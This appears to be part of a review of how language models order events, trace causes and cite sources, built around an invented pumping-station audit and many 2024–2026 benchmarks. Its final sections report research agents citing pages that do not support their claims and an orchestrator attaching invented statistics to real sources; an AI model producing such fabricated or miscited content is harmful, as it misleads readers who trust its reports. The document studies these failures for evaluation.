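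### Allen's 13 relations

Many events last for some time, so "before" and "after" can't describe every pair of them. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen set out the 13 ways two time intervals can relate. Twelve of them form six pairs of inverses, such as "before" and "after". The table gives invented examples from the pumping station, where the inspection was outstanding from its postponement on 2 March until the failure on 8 March.

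| X to Y (Y to X) | Condition | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| before (after) | X ends, and Y starts later | The postponement | The failure |
| meets (met by) | X ends exactly when Y starts | Okafor's time on duty | Lindt's time on duty |
| overlaps (overlapped by) | X starts first, and Y starts before X ends and outlasts it | Okafor's time on duty | The time the inspection was outstanding |
| starts (started by) | Both start together, and X ends first | Lindt's first shift | Lindt's time on duty |
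| during (contains) | X starts after Y and ends before it | The alarm | Lindt's time on duty |
| finishes (finished by) | Both end together, and X starts later | The time from the alarm to the failure | The time the inspection was outstanding |
| equals | Both start and end together | The repair | The station's shutdown |

Each relation specifies how X's start and end each compare with Y's start and end. Each of these four comparisons can come out as earlier, equal or later, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Only 13 are possible, because an interval can't end before it starts.

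Two relations can also be combined to infer a third. If Okafor's time on duty meets Lindt's, and Lindt's meets the next engineer's, then Okafor's must come before the next engineer's. But if the postponement came before the failure, and the failure came after the alarm, any of the 13 relations could hold between the postponement and the alarm. An auditor needs the dates in the logs to order those two.

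*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on such rules in the abstract, for Allen's relations and several other systems for describing time and space. All the models did better than guessing, but none was always right. With a real text, a model also has to find the relations before it can combine them.

### Every pair of events in 360 narratives

In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether models could identify the temporal relation between every pair of events in a story. They wrote 360 English narratives, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh, with a median of 241 words and 17 events. Only 22 mention a year or a day of the month. They labelled each pair of events with one of Allen's relations.

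Each model received a narrative and a numbered list of its events, and had to fill in a grid with a row and a column for every event. For 17 events, the grid holds 272 relations, because each pair appears once in each direction. The researchers scored one direction against their own labels and used the other to check for contradictions.

Four of the five models were low-cost models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.7-Flash. The fifth, Mistral Nemo, is from 2024 and returned almost nothing usable. The run cost less than nine dollars in total, so the results are weak evidence about the most expensive models.

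The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 13 relations, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a program that always answers "before" is right for 60.7% of the pairs, even though its macro-F1 is only 0.058. DeepSeek's model had the best macro-F1, at 0.270, followed by GPT-6 Luna at 0.215. Yet DeepSeek's accuracy was 45.2%, well below that of always answering "before".

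Much of that shortfall comes from how the researchers read the grids. Their program accepted a row only if it had the right number of symbols, and otherwise treated the whole row as unanswered. DeepSeek's model wrote the wrong number of symbols in 18.3% of its rows, usually one too many or too few, and most often in the long rows of the largest grids. As a result, only 60% of its pairs counted as answered.

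The researchers later wrote a program that tolerates more errors. It lines up a faulty row from the left end and then from the right, and keeps the symbols where the two readings agree. It fills some of the remaining gaps using the answer for the same pair in the opposite direction. This raised DeepSeek's share of answered pairs to 83.6% and its macro-F1 to 0.301, and brought its accuracy level with always answering "before". The low headline score therefore partly measures how well a model fills in a large grid.

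DeepSeek's model was right on 75.3% of the pairs that counted as answered under the strict rule, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before". Its accuracy fell from 82.3% in narratives with 8 to 15 events to 68.6% in those with more than 40, and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 80.3% to 58.7%. The number of events predicted the models' macro-F1, while the number of words made no significant difference. The longest narrative has only 1,279 words, so models can get the order wrong even in texts far too short for long-input effects to matter.

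The models recognised "before", "after" and containment best, and almost never recognised an overlap. Overlaps made up only 2.5% of the pairs, so the exact scores are uncertain, but no model's F1 on overlaps exceeded 0.07. DeepSeek's model labelled 24% of one kind of overlap as "before". In the pumping-station file, that mistake would place the end of Okafor's time on duty before the inspection became outstanding, and so clear Okafor of postponing it.

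Most errors came from misreading the text, not from combining relations badly. In only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart did the model have two correct relations but get the one that follows from them wrong. The share was smaller for the other models. A program that combines relations for the model would therefore fix few of its mistakes.

### Flashbacks

Of the pairs in which one event clearly happened first, 23.9% appeared in reverse order in the narratives. DeepSeek's model got 41.5% of these reversed pairs right, compared with 54.3% of the others, counting unanswered pairs as wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers that DeepSeek's model, GPT-6 Luna and the Gemini model gave for reversed pairs matched the narration order.

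Sakhawat and colleagues then ran a regression to isolate the effect of reversal, controlling for the distance between the sentences and for the correct answer. The effect was not significant for any of the four main models, but they acknowledge that the regression could not have detected it. They scored each pair in the order of the event list, so the correct answer was "after" exactly when the list put the later event first, and controlling for the correct answer also removed the influence of the list.

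A second regression included the interaction between list order and narrative order. Accuracy dropped significantly for three of the four models when both the list and the narrative put the later event first. DeepSeek's model was right on 91–92% of answered pairs when at least one of the two matched the order of events, but on 73.9% when neither did. GPT-6 Luna fell to 71.1% in that case. The Gemini model did badly whenever the list put the later event first, even if the narrative didn't.

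The list and the narration matched in order for 93.3% of all pairs, so the mixed cases are relatively few. Still, many systems first extract a list of events and then reason from it. An auditor can easily test whether the list's order is skewing the model's timeline by reordering the events, which should not change the timeline.

Video models also get flashbacks wrong. *NEST* (2026) reports that five of the seven models it tested scored zero on relations that involve flashbacks, including larger models that did better on event relations overall.

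### A consistent timeline can be wrong

A grid is inconsistent if one cell puts the alarm before the failure and another puts the failure before the alarm. It is also inconsistent if it puts the postponement before the alarm, the alarm before the failure, and the failure before the postponement. A program can find these contradictions without reading the text, which makes them attractive to check.

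DeepSeek's model gave contradictory answers for only 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions, and 87.6% of its 242 complete networks of relations described a possible timeline. It was still wrong on 24.7% of the pairs it answered. Qwen3.7-Flash contradicted itself on 37.6% of pairs, so checking for contradictions does help distinguish between models, but it doesn't show which timelines are right.

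Sakhawat and colleagues also had a program change as few answers as possible to make each timeline consistent. On the pairs the models had answered, this raised accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and by less than 0.1 for DeepSeek's model. Most of the overall gain came from the program filling in missing answers, but writing "before" in every gap worked better.

The check is so weak because a wrong timeline can be free of contradictions. The postponement, the alarm, the failure and the interview could have happened in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, if no two coincided. None of these orders contradicts itself, but only one is correct. Finding a contradiction therefore proves that at least one relation is wrong, but finding none doesn't prove that they are all right. A model that misreads one date and then reasons carefully from it will produce a consistent but false timeline.

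The researchers gave contradictory labels in 32 narratives, always because they treated "meets" as transitive (if A meets B and B meets C, then A meets C). They have not measured how well human annotators agree on the full set, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

An auditor should check each date in a model's timeline separately against the text, including dates that cause no contradiction. To make this easier, the model can quote the words that place each event in time and name the day they count from. For example, if a report dated 9 March says an event happened "yesterday", the model can quote "yesterday" and give 9 March as the day it counts from.

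*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) gave 40 novels to seven models from early 2025 and asked, among other things, how much time passes in the story. It had no human answers to check against, so it compared each model's estimate for the whole book with the sum of its estimates for single chapters. This tests whether the estimates agree, not whether they are correct. A flashback chapter can add ten years to the sum without making the story any longer, so a model could score well by wrongly including those years in its estimate for the whole book.

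The models' summaries and their accounts of where characters were became less stable in books of more than 64,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's score for time estimates fell from 0.58 on the shortest novels to 0.38 on the longest, close to the 0.35 for randomly matched answers, while the score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. But these scores are weak evidence of whether a model followed the order of events, because shuffling the chapters had no consistent effect on the estimates, and models that received only the title and author did about as well.

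### Longer lists and explicit dates

Explicit dates make ordering easier, but models can still get a long list wrong. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to put twentieth-century events in chronological order. They used only events whose year the model had already given correctly, so ignorance of the dates could not explain its errors. They measured partial success with Kendall's τ, where (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order.

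| Events in the list | Lists entirely correct | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 90.5% |

A list of 20 events contains 190 pairs, so ordering 93.5% of them correctly still leaves about 12 in the wrong order. An auditor who spot-checked a few pairs would probably find nothing wrong, although none of the 20-event lists was entirely correct.

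Reasoning before answering removed the problem in a similar test on American presidents. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, sorted every list correctly, including the full list of 43 presidents. So did GPT-5, released in August 2025, at medium or high reasoning effort. In the example Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman give, Claude worked out the presidents' terms of office before sorting the names. Current models can presumably do this too, but this method only works if the model can find a date for each item. In the 360 narratives, most events had no date to sort by, and the four 2026 models still made errors at medium reasoning effort.

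In *Sequential-NIAH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find events as well as order them. They scattered sets of ordered items, such as dated diary entries, through texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and asked models to list the items in order. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, got 63.5% of the answers right. Answers that left out an item or added a wrong one also counted as failures, so many of the failures may have nothing to do with order.

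Yu and colleagues then shuffled the items among the same places in the text. Gemini's average accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% on the original versions of those questions to 64.1%. Adding one or two similar but irrelevant items lowered it to 53.9%. When the text states each date, narration order seems to affect accuracy less than confusion between the right items and similar ones.

Results for newer models look better, partly because of how the answers are scored. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real documents of up to 256,000 tokens. In one task, the model has to put the shuffled parts of an article back in order. The ordering tasks were among the easiest in the test, and the leading models averaged above 80 on them. But the score counts pairs of parts in the right order. An article split into nine parts has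 36 pairs, so a score of 80 can leave about seven in the wrong order.

A model may also be able to reassemble an article by matching the end of one part to the start of the next, without working out when anything happened. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) likewise tests the order in which events are told, by asking two Llama models which of two passages came earlier in a novel. Good results on such tests wouldn't show that a model can take events told out of sequence and put them in the order they happened, which some of WILDTRACE's questions require.

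### Order lost in the search

A retrieval step can ignore the order of events before the model reads anything. Suppose the pumping station's owner searches for other sites where someone postponed an inspection and a valve then failed. The search may also return sites where a valve failed first and the repairs delayed an inspection, because those reports describe the same kinds of events.

*Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (Eirew, Avisar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with 6,079 disaster reports. Each of the 50 queries was a short timeline, such as a storm followed by flooding, displacement and aid. A report counted as relevant only if it supported every event and did not contradict their order. GPT-5.2 judged relevance, and two of the researchers largely agreed with its judgements on a sample of 50.

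The researchers compared four modern search models, which try to match meaning, with BM25, a much older method that scores shared words and ignores their order. BM25 found 77% of the relevant reports in its first 50 results, and the best modern model found 65%. Telling the models to pay attention to the order, or joining the events with "then", did not consistently improve the results. All four modern models are small, so larger ones might do better.

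Eirew and colleagues then built a ranking method that enforces the order. A language model first sorts each report's sentences by when their events happened. A small model then scores how well each query event i matches each sentence j, written S(i, j). The best total for the first i events and the first j sentences is

F(i, j) = max{ F(i−1, j−1) + S(i, j), F(i−1, j) + g, F(i, j−1) }

The first option matches event i to sentence j, the second leaves event i unmatched at a penalty g, and the third skips sentence j without a penalty. Because the calculation only moves forward through both lists, it can't match a later event to an earlier sentence.

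The researchers measured how near the top the first relevant report appeared, with 1 meaning it always came first. The score was 0.70 with the order enforced and 0.55 with the same matching scores but no constraint on order. Qwen3-Rerank, a standard ranking model, reached 0.69 without any explicit ordering, though it ranked the relevant reports as a group less well.

Sorting the sentences by time added little to the score. When the researchers left them in their original order, it was still 0.67, and the difference was not statistically significant. Disaster reports mostly describe events in the order they happened, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a report that begins with the failure, as the pumping station's does.

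Retrieval can also make a model get the order of events wrong. Many systems cut documents into passages, so a sentence containing "yesterday" may reach the model without the date at the top of the report. If the system then sorts the passages by relevance, the model also reads the events out of order. An auditor with the retrieval log can check whether each passage still includes its document's date, then sort the passages by date and ask the model the question again.

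## Why do causal chains break or reverse?

A model can get every date right and still be wrong about what caused what. The pumping station's pressure alarm came two days before the valve failed, but that order alone doesn't show that a pressure problem caused the failure. General knowledge that pressure problems can damage valves makes the link more plausible, but to conclude that one did so here, an auditor needs something in the file that connects the two events.

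*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) calls an event a direct cause if it is sufficient to produce another, and an enabling one if it creates the conditions for the other without being sufficient. Postponing an inspection leaves corrosion undiscovered but doesn't damage the valve, so the postponement is a contributing cause that enabled the failure, provided that somebody would have acted on the inspector's finding. The alarm is at most a sign, because the valve would have failed even if the alarm had been broken. Corrosion may have produced both the pressure problem and the failure. A summary that lists the alarm among the causes moves the blame from Okafor's decision to Lindt's shift.

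### Stories told backwards

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models confuse the order in which a story presents events with the order of cause and effect. A revised version was published at a conference as *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (2026). The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B) are from 2024, so the results don't show how current systems perform.

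The researchers had a model invent unrelated events, link them into chains of 4 to 20 events, and write a sentence for each link. This produced about 2,500 narratives, some told from cause to effect and others in reverse. One reversed narrative starts with a charity fundraiser, then goes back to the successful wine tasting that made it possible, and then to the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. Three graduate students who had not seen the original chains reconstructed them correctly from over 98% of 150 sampled narratives, so the texts were clear enough for people to follow.

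The researchers then asked whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly, in five ways:

- They asked the question alone.
- They told the model to reason step by step first.
- They put worked examples before the question.
- They had the model extract a causal graph, here a list of all the events in causal order, and a program read the answer off the graph.
- They gave the model both its own graph and the narrative, then asked the question.

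Asking directly, asking for reasoning and giving examples all worked very well when the narrative ran from cause to effect. All three did much worse when it ran from effect to cause, because the models often assumed that the event mentioned earlier was the cause. Longer narratives made this worse. On these reversed narratives, answers read from the graph alone were about 50% more accurate than those from the three prompting methods, and as accurate as on forward narratives. Showing the model the narrative again alongside its graph eliminated this gain.

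The models could therefore work out the right causal order and still contradict it in their answers. Yamin and colleagues suggest that building the graph forces a model to work through the whole text, while a question about two events lets it take a shortcut.

Training may encourage this shortcut. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) found that after the small model Llama 2 was trained further on statements that one event came before another, it favoured the conclusion that the earlier event had caused the later one in 71% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes, because they learn from word order. The success of the extracted graphs counts against a claim this strong.

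The closest evidence from 2026 is mixed and concerns the order of events rather than their causes. Most of the errors that three models made on flashbacks matched the order in which the text told the events, but Sakhawat and colleagues report that only 47% of Qwen3.7-Flash's errors did.

A model may also stop too early when tracing a causal chain back. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) asked models for the most plausible cause of a story's final event. When the text presented the story's first cause as completed ("postponed") rather than ongoing ("was postponing"), the models named it much less often than human readers did. In the pumping-station file, such a model might name the corrosion as the cause without tracing the chain back to the postponement.

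### When the text contradicts common knowledge

Yamin and colleagues also wrote narratives in which events had unusual effects. In one, a woman's stressful job led to a lack of sleep, which made her more cheerful than usual. A model that relies on common knowledge will output that the job did not make her happier, although in the story it did.

For a more realistic test, the researchers took chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other websites. They presented some chains in sentences written by GPT-4o and others in the original web sentences, always in order from cause to effect. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

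| Text | Relation | Question alone | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | Fits common knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Generated sentences | Conflicts with it | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences | Fits common knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences | Conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Only about 5% of the relations in CauseNet conflicted with what the model treated as normal. The share is probably higher in audited files, since investigators often write reports because something unusual happened.

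The table probably makes the graph method look better than it is. The prompt told the model to arrange all the events in a single chain, in which each event causes every later one. The model could still get the direction wrong, but it could not answer that two events were unrelated, which was the mistake that common knowledge encouraged. In the pumping-station file, the same prompt would make the model include the alarm in the chain of causes. When the researchers used narratives in which some events had several causes or several effects, accuracy fell slightly and extracting a graph no longer helped much.

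Some of the answers marked as correct are also doubtful. One narrative made of web sentences is supposed to show that bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then rejection, then anger. But the rejection that follows from bad credit is a lender's refusal, while the angry person in the text is a bully with an abusive upbringing. A model that noticed that "rejection" refers to two different things, and so denied the connection, would be marked wrong.

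An auditor can still use the method with a different prompt. The prompt should ask the model to list each causal link with the words that support it, and should allow it to leave events unconnected. The model can then answer the question in a new session, using only the list.

### Missing links in real documents

On real documents, newer models rarely reverse causal links but leave many out. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) describes ReCITE, a test built from 292 academic papers that each centre on one causal diagram. The average paper has about 40,500 characters, and the average diagram has 25 factors and 37 links. The researchers removed each diagram and explicit references to it, then asked models to reconstruct it from the text, telling them how many factors to include.

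Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, scored highest, with an average F1 of 0.535. GPT-5.2 scored 0.510 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.501. Most of the links that Opus 4.5 proposed were valid (precision 0.85), but it missed most of the links it should have found (recall 0.31). Across the models, fewer than 1.1% of the links that matched the diagram ran in the wrong direction.

Giving the models the names of all the factors barely helped. With the names, Opus 4.5 scored 0.551 on the links, so the main difficulty was connecting the factors rather than finding them. The length of the paper also made almost no difference. How much the text stated explicitly mattered far more: scores were about half as high on the papers that mentioned the fewest factors as on those that mentioned the most.

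A diagram in one paper on farming in China's Qinba Mountains shows rainfall, sunshine and arable land each affecting grain output. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered none of these three links. Rainfall appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer. The answer connected arable land to cash crops instead of grain, and added flexible loans as another influence on cash crops.

The low recall overstates the problem, because each diagram shows what its authors chose to include. About 12% of the factors in the diagrams don't appear in the text. Between 85% and 90% of the links that models proposed had some support in the text, though only 17–33% matched the diagram. A model's account of a paper can therefore be defensible and still differ from the authors' own. Omissions remain a problem for an auditor, because checking each link in the model's account won't reveal a cause that the model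 left out.

ReCITE doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem with reversed stories, because Saklad and colleagues asked for a graph from the start, the method that prevented most reversals in the older experiment. Common knowledge also helps models get the direction right in many of these papers. For example, rain affects crops and not the other way round.

### Would it have happened anyway?

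Models can also find causes where there are none. *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of events from news articles, half of them causally related. In articles of under 300 words, GPT-3.5-turbo was 4 points more accurate on the related pairs than on the unrelated ones. In articles of 600 to 1,000 words, the gap was 47 points, because it claimed far too many causes. Qwen2.5-14B instead missed causes, especially in the short articles. Both models are old, so the figures matter less than the fact that the models erred in opposite directions. An auditor should test a system for both errors, on texts about as long as those it will be used on.

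The researchers reduced the bias by asking two separate questions. One asks whether the earlier event caused the later one. The other asks whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one, with everything that the earlier event didn't influence left unchanged. Two models answer each question five times, and the method compares the shares:

ΔP = P₁ − P₂

P₁ is the share of the ten answers that say the earlier event brought about the later one, and P₂ is the share that say the later one would have happened anyway. The method counts the earlier event as a cause if ΔP = P₁ − P₂ is above zero. Suppose four of ten answers say the alarm made the valve fail, but nine of ten say the valve would have failed without it. Then ΔP is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the method does not count the alarm as a cause.

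On the articles grouped by length, this raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 68.3% and 69.3% for the two models asked directly. The gain is small, and questions about what would have happened otherwise are hard, with the lowest average score in WILDTRACE. Answers about the postponement would probably split, because the file doesn't establish whether anyone would have repaired the valve in time. An auditor can treat such a split as a reason to look for the missing evidence, such as how quickly the station had acted on earlier inspections.

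### When every statement matters

A model can fail to follow a long chain even if each link is simple and the text contains nothing else. *NeedleChain* (Moon and Lim, 2026) tested this with statements about pay. For example, Okafor received $400 last week, Lindt earns twice as much as Okafor, and Marsh earns half as much as Lindt. A model needs all three statements to work out what Marsh received. These links are arithmetical rather than causal, but the model still has to carry the result of each link to the next.

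The forward version gives the statements in the order needed to solve the problem. The backward version reverses that order, and the mixed version shuffles the statements. For comparison, a lookup version states each person's pay directly. The table shows the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 200 problems of each kind.

| Statements | Lookup | Forward | Mixed | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
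| 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 98% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 94% | 86% | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 80.5% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 68.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 47.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Even 200 statements are only about 2,000 tokens, so input length can't explain much of the drop. With 50 statements, the models mostly mentioned everyone but got the sums wrong, and they increasingly skipped people as the number of statements grew. Moon and Lim found that in shuffled texts the skipped people tended to come in the middle of the chain of reasoning, wherever their statements appeared in the text. The prompt asked for a "brief explanation", which may have encouraged the models to skip people.

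More reasoning helped only a little. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B solved 24% of the backward problems with 50 statements. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, solved 86.5% of the forward problems of that length but 19% of the backward ones, even though it wrote almost three times as much on the backward ones. GPT-4o mostly did worse on the chains when it could write code. Current models can probably follow much longer chains, though the GraphWalks results suggest that they still find following links harder than looking links up.

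### How errors add up

If a model gets each link right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n links right is pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that chance is about 60% for ten links and 36% for twenty. To get a ten-link chain entirely right 95% of the time, the model would have to get each link right about 99.5% of the time.

Links are independent if getting one wrong doesn't change the chance of getting another wrong, but errors often share a source. A model that wrongly puts Lindt on duty on 2 March will also be wrong about who postponed the inspection and whether the engineer in the interview had told the truth.

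Shared errors can make the true figure higher or lower than 60%. In 100 chains of ten links each, a link accuracy of 95% means that 50 of the 1,000 links are wrong. If each wrong link is in a different chain, 50 chains are entirely right. If all 50 are in just five chains, the other 95 are right. The share of chains that are entirely right can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

The chance of getting a link right also depends on the rest of the text. In NeedleChain, the formula works fairly well for forward chains. Based on the score at 50 statements, it predicts 65% at 100 and 42% at 200, close to the actual 68.5% and 47.5%. For backward chains, it predicts 64% at 50 statements based on the score at 10, but the model scored only 13.5%. Extrapolating from short chains could therefore badly overestimate a system's accuracy on long ones.

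A model can also reach the right answer without getting every link right. If two people earn the same, it can skip the statement that connects them and still reach the correct sum. Moon and Lim counted such answers as wrong, but an auditor who compares only the final answers would accept them. A model might likewise attribute the valve's failure to the postponement without identifying the corrosion that connects the two.

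Because errors share sources, checking links at random is inefficient. An auditor who finds one wrong link should next check the others that rely on the same name, date or assumption.

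## Do citations show what an answer rests on?

An auditor checking one link in a model's account will usually start with the citation next to it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds support for a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds what led the model to write it. Citation scores measure only corroboration, while removing documents tests for contribution.

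### How citation scores work

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined the two standard scores for its benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall is the share of sentences that the cited passages, read together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages still support the sentence without it. If the cited passages together don't support the sentence, all its citations score zero.

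A separate model, the checker, decides whether the passages imply the sentence. It agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

The log of 2 March and the roster together support the statement that Okafor postponed the inspection, but neither supports it alone. Citing both therefore gives a recall and precision of 1, while citing only the log gives a recall of 0.

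The false summary of the duty engineer can score just as well. Suppose it cites the log, the alarm log and the interview note, one for each clause. A checker that takes "duty engineer" to mean the same person throughout will accept the sentence, so recall is 100%. Each passage is needed for its own clause, so precision is 100% too. But nothing in the file supports the claim that one person did all three things.

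Citing the roster as well could even lower the score. If the checker misses the handover, it will treat the roster as irrelevant, because the other three passages seem to support the sentence without it. Precision then falls to 75%, even though the roster is the only document that reveals the error. A checker that detected the handover would reject the whole sentence.

### When the support is spread over several documents

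Some scores can't detect joint support. *MiRAGE*, described in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), compares each small claim with each cited source separately and keeps the best result. This rule rejects the true statement about Okafor, because neither the log nor the roster is enough on its own, and accepts the false summary, because each of its clauses matches one source.

*Dr.Credit* (2026) gives the checker all the cited sources at once and has it judge how well they cover the claim together. In its example, one source states that a company launched in 2024 and another that it raised $10 million. A checker used this way would accept the statement about Okafor. But it still checks the claim one proposition at a time, so it could also accept a sentence that merges two companies with the same name.

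Such checks assume that a sentence is supported if all its parts are. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) adopts the explicit rule that a text implies a sentence if and only if it implies every atomic fact in the sentence. The rule works only if the list of facts preserves the sentence's full meaning. Splitting the false summary into three facts about "the duty engineer" drops the claim that all three concern the same person. *TriQua* (2026) attaches details such as cause and sequence to each fact as qualifiers. This helps when the text marks those details with words like "because" or "later", but often the text only implies them.

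In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested summaries in which every event is real but the order is false. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model then wrote the shuffled events up as a continuous text. In one example, Amy's outing with John seems to provoke Mike's violence, although the violence came first in the original.

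The researchers measured how often an evaluator scores the true summary above the false one. FActScore, which checks facts one at a time, did so 50.45% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did best at 64.23% when it compared the whole summary with the source. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, but FActScore would still ignore the order of the facts. A version that also checks event order beat the other fact-by-fact methods by over 8%.

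A citation can also be insufficient even when the conclusion is right. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 claims that did not follow from the premises people had cited for them. For most of these claims, the result changed when the check included every premise in the problem. In one case, the writer had cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of two parliaments, but not the premise that he was a German politician. An auditor who finds a citation insufficient should therefore search the rest of the file before rejecting the claim.

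### Audits of research agents and AI search

Research agents search the web, read what they find and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited reports by 14 models, all older than today's strongest. A program paired each sentence with its links, tested whether the links worked and fetched the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

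For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 48% of its citations passed. An auditor therefore learns very little from checking only whether a link opens a page on the right topic.

The design probably makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that needs two pages would fail on both. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers of such reports often leave readers to work out what each citation supports. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that 71 of 89 sentences with several citations had all of them at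 the end.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Link and relevance scores hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Part of the drop could also be judge error, since the judge would wrongly fail sentences that combine more pages.

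Other audits report very different error rates, partly because they count different things:

- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by biomedical agents. Only 0.7% pointed to a record that doesn't exist, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim.
- *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims.
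- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.
- Rasheed and colleagues cite a range of 40–80% from DeepTRACE, an audit of research agents.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) also measures how much of the available support the citations leave out. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are right, so its accuracy is 4/7. But there are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the citations cover only four of them, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10.

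How an auditor checks the sources can change the result as much as the choice of system. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that giving the checker only the start of each passage multiplies the apparent rate of unsupported citations. When a checker in the same study was set to catch 90% of citations to plainly wrong passages, it caught only 37% of more realistic errors.

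Compressing sources can also make citations unreliable. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that summarised passages before the model answered from them. Its citations had a precision of 0.86 when checked against the summaries and 0.12 when checked against the original text. The exact gap is uncertain because the same automatic checker located the original passages and scored the citations, and no human checked the results. An auditor should still check that a citation leads to the original document and not to the system's summary of it.

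### Where the citations go wrong

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors in three open research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among agents that search and summarise, agents that write notes, and an orchestrator that assembles the final report. Citation recall in the reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

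The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, which let them distinguish four errors: making something up, relying on a note that had no citation, omitting the citation altogether, and carrying over only some of the citations needed. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or snippets with an error. A dash means the researchers have no figure for that step in that system.

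| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a snippet from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all the pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents made far fewer mistakes when they worked from one page than when they combined several. The comparison is confounded because AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models for some steps than for others. The figures are also approximate, because the judge was a language model that matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

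The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 70% of these were citation errors, and the rest were invented content. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the identifiers of internal notes, which readers cannot open. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source.

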